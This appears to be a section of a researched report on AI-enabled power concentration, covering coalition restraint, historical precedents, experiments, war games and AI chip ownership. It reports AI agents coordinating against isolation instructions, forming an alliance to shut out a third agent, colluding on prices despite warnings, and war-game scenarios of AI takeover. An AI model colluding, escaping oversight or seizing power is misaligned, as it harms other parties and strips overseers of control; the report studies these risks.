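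### Whether many AI systems could restrain one

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that many AI systems could jointly restrain any one that tried to dominate. This is called the AI Leviathan argument, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace among its subjects. It is close to Altman's original case for spreading AI, except that the AI systems themselves do the restraining. But, as with a coalition of states, systems strong enough to defeat an aggressor together could become a dominant bloc.

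The argument requires the systems to be reasonably independent. Developers run many copies of each model, so a million AI systems might come from only three or four models. Copies share their training, so a flaw that made one join an aggressor would probably affect the rest. Suppose again that a newly built system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independently built systems shares them, but with 20 copies of one system the chance is still only 10 per cent.

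Forethought raises the same concern about hidden loyalties, because an entire AI workforce could be copied from a few compromised systems. The copies would not necessarily act together, since their owners could give them different information and instructions, and even assign some to watch the others. But separate instructions don't guarantee that copies will act separately. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves on a message board were supposed to be working in isolation.

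A more varied population of AI systems would be harder for an aggressor to recruit or defeat with a single method. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the same safety technique might not work on every kind of system.

### The case for concentrating power

Some people who worry about AI-enabled dictatorship still think that concentrating control would be less dangerous than spreading it. They argue mainly that wide access would arm reckless people. A gun gives its owner limited power, but an AI system that can design new weapons or a more capable AI might give its owner far more. If 1,000 people independently controlled such systems, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would do so within a year would be 63 per cent.

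Defenders would have to be ready for every kind of attack that widely available AI systems might invent. Governments could try to prevent attacks by monitoring every laboratory and data centre, but whoever ran that surveillance would have much of the power that wide access was supposed to keep from any one actor.

Advocates of concentration also argue that competition for power may corrupt people more than secure power does. Many cruel rulers feared being overthrown, or wanted other people's land and labour. Someone with sole control of an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. With good advice and plenty of time, an ordinary, fairly kind person might become a better ruler. Several rivals with powerful AI would instead have to keep putting resources into competing, and the most ruthless might win.

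No ruler has ever had such security, so history can't test this directly, but it does give some reasons for doubt. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium but had almost unlimited power in the Congo, where his regime committed atrocities on a vast scale. The contrast suggests that limits on a ruler can matter more than the ruler's character, although Leopold also had an economic motive that the owner of a superintelligence might lack. But a ruler who needs nothing from people has less reason to look after them. Forethought points out that governments funded by natural resources instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, and that revenue from AI could have a similar effect. The people most likely to gain sole control may also be unusually ambitious or ruthless.

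Good advice helps only a ruler who wants to hear it. Leaders have often preferred advisers who agree with them, and a ruler could train an AI system to be equally agreeable. Better information would prevent many practical mistakes, such as farming policies that cause famine, but it might not change a ruler's religious beliefs or make a ruler care about a group of people they disregard. A single ruler's mistake could affect everyone, and as Bostrom warned of singletons, there would be no other state to move to.

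Concentrated power might also last much longer with AI. Past dictators have died, and their successors have sometimes changed course. Forethought warns that a ruler could use AI systems to enforce the same goals far into the future. Nobody could make such a ruler reconsider, though an advocate of concentration might reply that a secure ruler would have centuries to do so.

Even a ruler who made no mistakes would leave everyone else dependent on one person's goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit regards such dependence as a loss of freedom in itself, since a slave with a kind master is still a slave. A company or government that gained this power without its subjects' consent would therefore wrong them, even if they later became richer. Broad public consent would weaken this objection, but it would be hard to obtain if major advances in AI took only months.

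The 63 per cent annual risk from reckless individuals assumes that nobody stops any of their attempts. If defenders with better AI stopped 99 per cent of them, the risk would fall to about 1 per cent a year. That would still be far too high for a catastrophe that could end civilisation, and some weapons might be much harder to stop.

Governments could restrict the most dangerous systems without handing them to a single ruler. Forethought suggests sharing general-purpose AI widely, while having several government bodies supervise weapons development and several people monitor the use of advanced hacking systems. Few people could then use the most dangerous capabilities, but others could see what they were doing and stop them.

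## What history shows about stopping a dominant power and restraining a technology

Scenario analyses can show how an actor might come to dominate, but not how often such attempts succeed. History gives some indication, because states have often faced a rival that threatened to overpower them all, and governments and scientists have tried several times to hold back a dangerous technology.

### How often one state has come out on top

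Many scholars of international relations expect states to combine against any power that threatens to dominate them. According to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), nearly all the evidence for this comes from modern Europe and the world since 1900. The book adds eight case studies from other places and periods, and *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), an article by the same group, also tests the theory. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

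Kaufman and colleagues call a group of states balanced if it has two or more great powers of roughly similar strength. Hegemony means that one state effectively controls another's foreign policy. They classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Rome meets this standard, although the Parthian Empire and many German tribes remained outside its control. The standard is much easier to meet than that for Bostrom's singleton, which no state has ever come close to becoming.

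Under a stricter definition, a state balances only if it is trying to check the potential hegemon, whether by forming alliances, building up its own forces or copying the stronger state's methods. Joining the strongest state against a local rival does not count.

In these cases, one power usually came to dominate. This contradicts the prediction that power stays balanced, though states may still have tried to keep it balanced and failed.

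*Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, by the political scientist Frendem (2016), seems to disagree. It describes a world of several great powers as the most common arrangement in history, with examples that include the Greek city-states and China before unification. The Chinese example can support both views. The states fought one another for about two and a half centuries, and power was mostly balanced during that time, but the period ended in an empire when Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE.

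For AI, the ending probably matters more, because a winner might be able to stay in power indefinitely. The Qin dynasty, by contrast, collapsed after about fifteen years, although another dynasty soon rebuilt the empire.

### Why coalitions failed

Kaufman and colleagues offer several hypotheses about why coalitions fail, including free riding. Suppose a rising power threatens five states, each of which would lose 10 if that power won. Any of them can spend 3 on an army that reduces the rising power's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The army is worth 2 to each state, or 10 to all five together, but the state that builds it spends 3. If each state considers only its own interests, none of them builds an army.

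States far from a rising power can leave its neighbours to fight it, or join it for a share of the spoils. The neighbours may accept mild hegemony because resisting could get them destroyed. A skilful conqueror encourages this by offering states separate deals, as Qin did to break up its rivals' alliances. Qin also bribed officials at their courts.

The coalition models described earlier leave out this problem because their players give up nothing by joining a winning coalition. In practice, a country that refuses to sell chips to a leading AI developer loses the revenue, while every other country that fears the leader shares the benefit.

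Uncertainty about which power is the greatest threat makes it even harder to form a coalition. Several powers may want to dominate, so states that weaken one may help another. In 201 BCE the Greek states of Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was closer and seemed more dangerous. Rome defeated Macedon, and by 146 BCE it controlled Greece. Similarly, OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google and became a contender for the lead.

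Frendem's theory centres on this choice between dangers. A great power has to worry about its neighbours as well as a potential hegemon. If it opposes the hegemon, it uses up resources it may need against its neighbours, who can respond by allying with the hegemon. Joining the hegemon protects it from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely. Frendem therefore expects states to join when their neighbours seem the greater threat, and he reports that European cases from 1683 to 1913 support his theory well. Similarly, an AI company losing customers to a competitor of its own size may accept chips or money from the leader, even if it would prefer the leader to be weaker.

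Conquest adds to a state's power only if the state can use what it takes. Ruling distant territory is expensive, and people with a strong local identity are more likely to rebel. Kaufman and colleagues expect empires to grow larger and last longer when rulers find better ways to govern and communicate. They think such methods can quickly change the balance between states. AI policing and administration could be among these methods.

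A conqueror could absorb some of an AI company's resources more easily than others. It could run a copied model immediately, and it might be able to use captured chips if it had the electricity and spare parts. Researchers could leave the country or refuse to work, but this would be less of an obstacle as AI takes over more of their work.

A balance of power has sometimes survived because new states joined it. Russia and the United States, both on the edge of the European system, helped defeat states that threatened to dominate its centre. The competition over AI already involves the whole world, so no great power is left outside to join it. New companies could still appear, and countries with few AI resources could acquire more, but they would have to do so before the leader was strong enough to stop them.

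### Armies provoke more resistance than trade

The United States has been by far the strongest military power since the end of the Cold War, but the other great powers have not formed an alliance against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that this is less puzzling than it seems. They found that over the last five centuries, great powers often formed coalitions against a potential hegemon within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the global system. When power in the global system was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

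The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes an explanation of why states have more reason to oppose a leading land power than a leading sea power. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and replace a government, so other states have strong reasons to oppose whoever has the largest one. Sea powers have smaller armies and less interest in occupying other great powers. They build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. The leading sea power has usually also been the leading economy, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain was in the eighteenth and nineteenth.

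Other states may resent a sea power's control of markets, but they fear it less than an invasion. They can also gain by siding with the sea power, which may protect them from a nearby land power, give them access to its markets, or share the spoils of a war it is likely to win. Levy and Thompson add that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, so the leading sea power's most determined opponents are likely to be other states that want to lead at sea.

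These findings are about relations between great powers, and weaker societies often fared very differently. Britain had little interest in conquering France, but it conquered India. So a leader that seems harmless to its strongest rivals may still dominate those who can't resist.

### Which kind of power an AI leader resembles

A company that sells access to its AI models looks more like a trading power, because its customers become more productive and most of them would lose by boycotting it. The same applies to a country whose companies supply much of the world with AI. If Levy and Thompson's pattern holds, most states will try to get good terms from such a leader, and only those that hope to lead themselves will try hard to oppose it.

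An AI leader may want more than trade, and it may be able to go from trading with other states to threatening them faster than past leaders could. Britain would have needed years to raise and train an army large enough to conquer continental Europe, and its neighbours would have noticed. A data centre that serves customers can also run systems that design weapons or break into foreign networks, and outsiders may not be able to tell what it is doing. Other states might already depend on the leader by the time they recognised it as a threat.

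States could therefore follow both patterns in turn, joining the leader while it is mainly a supplier and trying to resist once it threatens them. Coalitions would then form late, whereas in Niou and Ordeshook's model states foresee a majority and act while they still can.

A leader can also depend on other countries. If it still buys foreign chips or machine tools, it could lose access to them by threatening the countries that make them.

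### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have threatened to attack the Soviet Union unless Soviet leaders accepted inspections, or gone to war to stop them from building a bomb, but no American president tried either. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others had suggested using the threat of war to bring atomic weapons under international control.

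The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 9 bombs in the middle of 1946 and 13 a year later, stored in parts that took a trained crew about two days to assemble. It had few aircraft that could carry them and poor information about where Soviet nuclear facilities were. It was also sending most of its soldiers home, and if it had attacked, the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe.

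The stockpile grew to about 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, but that still might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of American officers, headed by General Hubert Harmon, examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow its army's advance.

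Political and moral limits also mattered. Americans were tired of war, and an unprovoked attack would have horrified many of them and many of their allies. President Truman reserved the decision to use the bomb for himself, and in 1948 he refused to transfer custody of the weapons from a civilian agency to the armed forces. It is hard to say how much each of these restraints contributed, since a president who lacked the means to win already had a reason not to attack. The United States probably lacked both the ability and the political will that pimpale's standard for a decisive strategic advantage requires.

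Soviet leaders defied the United States despite its nuclear monopoly. They tightened their hold on Eastern Europe and in 1948 blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States answered with an airlift of food and coal.

Western European states allied with the country that had the bomb. They founded NATO with the United States and Canada in April 1949 because they feared the nearby Soviet army much more than they feared the United States. This is what Levy and Thompson's explanation would predict.

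The monopoly ended that August, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on an American design that its spies had obtained. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. The United States still had about 300 bombs in 1950 against perhaps 5 for the Soviet Union, but it now faced a rival that would soon be able to retaliate.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs suggests that even sole control of a revolutionary weapon may not bring domination, and that secrets may leak sooner than the leader expects. Both lessons are relevant to AI, but the comparison is weak in important respects. Advanced AI might be able to do things an atomic bomb can't, such as find hidden factories, police a conquered country and help design its successor. A few more years of monopoly might also have changed the outcome, because American bomb production was growing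 quickly when the Soviet Union caught up.

The outcome also depended on who had the lead. No one can know what Stalin, or a less restrained American president, would have done with four years of sole control of nuclear weapons.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

During its monopoly, the United States proposed handing atomic energy over to an international authority. A group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, developed the original plan in early 1946. The authority would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make material for bombs. Any such plant outside its control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess whether a country was using the plant for peaceful purposes.

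Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added requirements that the authority be able to punish violators and that no Security Council member be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs in stages, after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, and then discuss how to check compliance.

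Each side could have cheated under the order it preferred. If controls came first, as the United States wanted, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and could find reasons to keep them. The Soviet Union would have easily seen such a delay but found it hard to punish. If disarmament came first, as the Soviet Union wanted, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building its own, and a secret plant might have gone unnoticed in such a large and closed country.

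The United States would also have lost its monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union would have lost much of its secrecy and the chance to end that monopoly by building a bomb of its own. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet agreement.

It is unclear whether a better design would have worked. If both governments preferred joint control to an arms race, they faced a trust dilemma and failed to solve it. But Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and he may have wanted it whatever the United States did. Many Americans were also unwilling to share control. A race between states over AI could raise the same question of whether inspections or restraint should come first, because the leading country would want inspections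 before it slowed down, and the country behind would suspect that the inspections were meant to keep it behind.

### A pause that biologists kept

Scientists had more success with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. These included putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that lacked them, and inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. Nobody knew whether a modified organism might escape and cause disease.

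About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories used safeguards matched to the risk, but that researchers should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it.

Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause, but few had much reason to. Academic researchers get credit by publishing, and a published result would have revealed the violation. Those who waited lost some months of work and perhaps the chance to be first. There was hardly any industry yet, so they gave up little money, and no government saw the experiments as necessary for its security. Researchers also knew the pause would probably be short.

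Researchers found it harder to comply with restrictions as the potential rewards grew. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with other teams to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. They said they later destroyed the material, and the public did not learn of the violation for months. The violation caused no harm, but it suggests that the voluntary pause might not have held in a commercial race.

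Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for briefly pausing a specific kind of experiment when researchers know one another and publish their work, but a weaker one for a long halt to a technology that companies already sell and armies want.

### Fewer nuclear states than many expected

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. As of 2025, nine had them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

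Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined. Others, including South Korea and Taiwan, abandoned weapons programmes, largely because of American pressure. The treaty is only partly responsible for this record. Many countries with the skill to build a bomb, such as Japan and West Germany, already had American protection, so they gave up less by forgoing one than an isolated country would have.

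Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with reactors or enrichment plants could try to cheat. Making bomb material takes large facilities and leaves physical traces, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can compare the material a country declares with what they find. In 1992 they discovered that North Korea's declarations about its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea still announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. They learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then sought broader powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

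The treaty slowed the spread of a dangerous technology by accepting an unequal distribution of power, and it did not stop the leading states from improving their own technology. A similar agreement on AI might be easier to reach than one that restrained everyone, since the leading states would have the most to gain from it and the most power to enforce it. But it would do little to keep those states from racing one another, and it would make the existing concentration of AI resources harder to undo.

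### A treaty that one of its sponsors broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons but included no inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. It gave up little, because military planners did not consider the weapons very useful and the country could still deter attacks with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

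The first strong public sign of it was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. A senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments much better evidence, and in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

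A government thus broke a major treaty on a vast scale for well over a decade, and other countries could not prove it. Weapons laboratories could look much like vaccine laboratories, and the state controlled what its employees could say. The rest of the world survived the deception partly because the weapons were never used in a major war and countries had other means of deterrence. If a violator of an AI agreement gained a decisive strategic advantage, the countries it had deceived might have no such protection.

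Training a leading AI model, like making bomb material, requires large facilities with a lot of specialised equipment. Research on algorithms is more like biological research, because a small team can do it in ordinary buildings and the same work may be harmless or dangerous. An agreement that limited only large data centres might be fairly easy to check at first but become less effective as developers learned to do more with less compute. Historical cases can't show how well current technology could detect violations.

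### How much weight the precedents can bear

Only a handful of states led at sea during the five centuries that Levy and Thompson cover. Many of the coalitions they count were responses to the same few leaders, so they aren't independent tests of how states behave. The nuclear monopoly is a single case. With so few examples, one different decision by Truman or Stalin could have led us to the opposite conclusion.

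The selection of cases may also mislead. Empires tend to leave more records than the small states they absorb, which could make hegemony look more common than it was. With technologies, the bias could go either way, because a writer can choose Asilomar to show that restraint is possible or the Biological Weapons Convention to show that it is naive. Some apparent successes may involve technologies that few people strongly wanted, and some real successes may be forgotten because nothing happened. A fair test would list every technology that somebody seriously tried to restrain, then compare cases in which the temptation to continue was similar.

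None of these technologies improved itself, and most changed slowly enough for governments to respond. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, as Kokotajlo supposed, the same amount of progress would take between two weeks and five months. A rival's spies and engineers might speed up too, but diplomats and legislatures probably wouldn't speed up as much. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty about two decades after the first atomic bomb, and even the short pause on recombinant DNA took longer to produce agreed safeguards than such a race might allow.

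## Experiments, simulations and war games

Researchers can rerun an experiment with a single condition changed, which is impossible with the few historical cases of races and coalitions. They have had people play games for money, set AI agents (AI systems that act on their own) to compete with one another, and asked officials and experts to act out an AI crisis.

### People arming and bargaining in the laboratory

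In an experiment by Abbink (2019), two players could spend money on weapons in each round. The player with more weapons could then pay to strike, which destroyed nearly all of the other's ability to earn money and left the victim unable to strike back. The better-armed player therefore had something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

A balance of weapons was effective in keeping the peace. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's arsenals, presumably because an attacker might turn out to be weaker. Trade made a confrontation less likely, but it did not necessarily stop them from building weapons. Commercial ties between AI powers might similarly prevent a conflict without ending the race.

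In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (2015), Herbst, Konrad and Morath let two players bargain before deciding whether to fight. Greater inequality in strength led to more conflict when the players chose their own demands, but had no effect when they responded to a mediator's proposal. An even split is an obvious bargain between equals, but it is harder to guess what a player with a 70 per cent chance of winning will insist on. An outside proposal might therefore help unequal AI powers reach an agreement.

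Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied the kind of early attack that appears in Niou and Ordeshook's theory. Their game has two stages. In each, a rising power makes an offer to a declining power, which either accepts it or fights. The rising power's chance of winning a fight goes up between the stages.

An example with invented numbers shows why the declining power might fight. Suppose that 10 units are at stake in each of two stages, that the winner of a war in the first stage would take the units from both, and that the declining power's chance of winning falls from 70 to 30 per cent between the stages. If a war uses up 2 of its units, fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. If it waits, the rising power needs to offer it only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 in the second stage. To prevent a war, the rising power would therefore have to give it 11 units in the first stage, but there are only 10 to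 share.

| Declining power's chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | What it can secure later | What it needs now, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 70% to 30% | 2 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Falls from 70% to 60% | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Falls from 70% to 30% | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A smaller shift in power or a more damaging war makes a bargain possible. A binding promise does too, because the rising power could then offer 6 units in each stage.

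Participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. Such wars almost disappeared when fighting was expensive and the rising power's first offer was large enough. Communication and repeated dealings also made them less likely. Rival governments may get the same benefit from years of contact, but only if AI progress is slow enough for them to meet again before the balance of power shifts.

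An experiment needs at least three players to show whether allies would stay together after winning. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) used a seven-player simulation of power politics that people played over the internet. This made it possible to run a very large number of games and compare the distribution of power with the number of players left at the end. Human players can misjudge one another, as governments do, while the players in the balance-of-power models calculate perfectly. But human players lose very little if they are eliminated, so they may take risks that no head of state would.

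### Two AI agents shut out a third

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up a contest over compute among three AI agents, A, B and C. Each had to run a job with a 6-hour first stage and a 4-hour second stage on the same processor. The processor cost 30 dollars an hour for the first 20 hours and 150 dollars an hour for the next 24. Each agent began with 180 dollars, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower price, and earned 500 dollars by completing it. The second stage cost 600 dollars at the higher price, which no agent could afford.

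The agents queued in the order A, B, C, and an agent that finished a stage went to the back. It could also "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. The agents' objective was to maximise their own profit, and nobody told them to form alliances.

If they had simply waited in line, all three would have completed their first stages after 18 hours. Only 2 cheap hours would have remained, so nobody could have finished the job. Two agents could finish, however, if they divided all 20 cheap hours between them. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to do exactly that:

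1. A ran its first stage and moved C ahead of B.
2. C ran its first stage and moved A ahead of B.
3. A ran its second stage and moved C ahead of B again.
4. C ran its second stage and used up the last of the cheap hours.

B never got a turn at a price it could pay.

Huang and colleagues repeated the task six times. A used a guarantee in four of the trials and never chose B, which was already next in line. In some logs A wrote that it was "creating an ally". In others it wrote that helping C would not change its own profit but would unsettle its competitors, so it was not always planning a partnership. C guaranteed A in four trials and B in the other two, and often described guaranteeing A as a way to strengthen their alliance. A had used a guarantee in only four trials, so these counts don't show how often C was repaying a favour.

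A fee of 80 dollars per guarantee broke up the partnership. A and C still helped each other once, and A finished both of its stages. A then had nothing more to gain from C and did not pay to move C forward, so C completed only its first stage. A helped its partner only while doing so was free or useful to A, which is the danger the ruling-coalition model describes. The fee did not help B, because by then only 4 cheap hours remained and B's first stage needed 6.

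At least one agent had to fail, because the three jobs needed 30 cheap hours and there were only 20. The coalition decided which agent would fail, but it also allowed two agents to finish when none would have finished by waiting in line. It is therefore harder to say that the coalition harmed the group as a whole.

The same study examined whether AI sellers would keep prices high. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10, set a price each round and could message one another. The cheapest seller took the whole market, and sellers that tied for cheapest shared it. If all three charge 15, each earns about 1.7, but a seller that cuts to 14 earns 4. AI companies that had agreed to slow down would be similarly tempted to break their agreement.

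Huang and colleagues ran this ten-round game five times with each of three sets of instructions. They counted a run as collusive if prices gradually rose or stayed high. One run was collusive with the basic instructions, none were when they added advice to value long-term returns, and three were when they also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking personality. The difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. If the instructions made no difference, three collusive runs out of ten would all fall in the same group of five about one time in six.

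Across their experiments, Huang and colleagues found that warning agents not to collude, or telling them to behave fairly, was often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced these rules. But the results may depend heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions, as the price game suggests. The results are better evidence of what could happen if AI agents bargain over compute than of how governments or companies run by people will behave.

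### Playing out an AI race

War games put people in the roles of those who might make the decisions. Intelligence Rising, a game about advanced AI, usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams did make international agreements, but seldom agreed to slow down and often broke their agreements.

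This record is discouraging for voluntary restraint, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The 43 games share a design and a set of assumptions, so their results are not independent. The evidence also comes from the facilitators, who have their own biases. Players who have set aside an afternoon for an AI race, with no real country or company to lose, may also be reluctant to pause. War games are more useful for learning which moves players think of than for estimating how likely those moves are.

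*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in 2025, also drew on war games. The team held roughly 25 tabletop exercises while developing it. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and another in which developers slow down. The team chose both endings itself, so the scenario does not show how often players in the exercises slowed down.

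A participant in two later exercises in this series came away thinking that it mattered a great deal which country proposed a pause. In one game, an American government unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to stop development for as long as possible. China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because it would probably lose the race otherwise. Its player tried to make a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded and humans stayed in control.

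In the other game, China's government feared both losing control of AI and American domination. It had less compute and less international influence, and it had nothing to offer the United States, which was unwilling to stop. AI systems eventually took over. One American company's systems made up about a fifth of the world's AI systems at the start, and slightly more than half at one point. There were also thousands or millions of smaller groups of AI systems, but the five largest groups controlled around 90 per cent of the compute, money and access to powerful people.

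Two games are far too few to establish that a pause needs American leadership. The one led by China began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and one of the people involved thought the Chinese player could have been bolder. Still, the comparison suggests that the actor with the most power to bring about a slowdown may also be the one that expects to win without it, a difficulty that models with two equal rivals leave out.

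### What officials do when they expect to lose the race

RAND's exercises take about two hours and require no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which ten to sixteen people play senior officials advising the American president during an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions, covering nine scenarios, over about a year. He says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its researchers have now run hundreds.

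*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of a scenario about a race with China. Participants first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support.

Participants often recommended investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies. How much further they would go depended on what they thought AGI was. Some believed that the first country to build it would gain an advantage, and they favoured a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Others worried more about the safety of the technology and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

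The participants' disagreement was thus much like the one between the dominance and extinction doctrines. Any of them might have changed their mind after learning more about how long a lead would last, and Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. All the participants were advising the same president, so the exercise could not show whether China would have accepted an understanding or kept to it.

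Smith and colleagues ran four sessions of another scenario, in which the United States suffers a huge cyberattack and does not at first know who is responsible. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI systems acting on their own. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. A real accident of this kind might persuade rivals to halt AI development together, but only if they could establish fairly quickly that neither was behind it.

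Even governments that are not rivals may struggle to act together in time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. They needed help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

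## Who holds AI resources now

Most public estimates of who holds the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Companies seldom say how many chips they have, so Epoch starts from chip designers' reported sales and estimates who bought the chips. Nvidia, the largest designer, says about half of its data-centre revenue comes from four or five customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, adjusted slightly to fit each company's reported spending. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022.

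### Owners of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute had been sold by then. Press coverage of the data, reposted on longform.social, gives figures for the next four companies after Google.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
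|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4.75 | 24% |

Google holds the most, but far less than a majority. It would have to triple its holdings to match everyone else's current combined total. Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than Google, with 6 million, as do Microsoft and Meta, with 5.75 million. Amazon and Meta together hold slightly less than Google. Google could form a majority with Microsoft and either Amazon or Meta, but no two of these four companies hold one.

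Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies in the table held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The figures for individual companies are rough. Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up most of its compute, and Epoch's range for them is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Google's lead may therefore have grown, although Broadcom also planned to sell some of these chips to Anthropic.

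### Developers that use them

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
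| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

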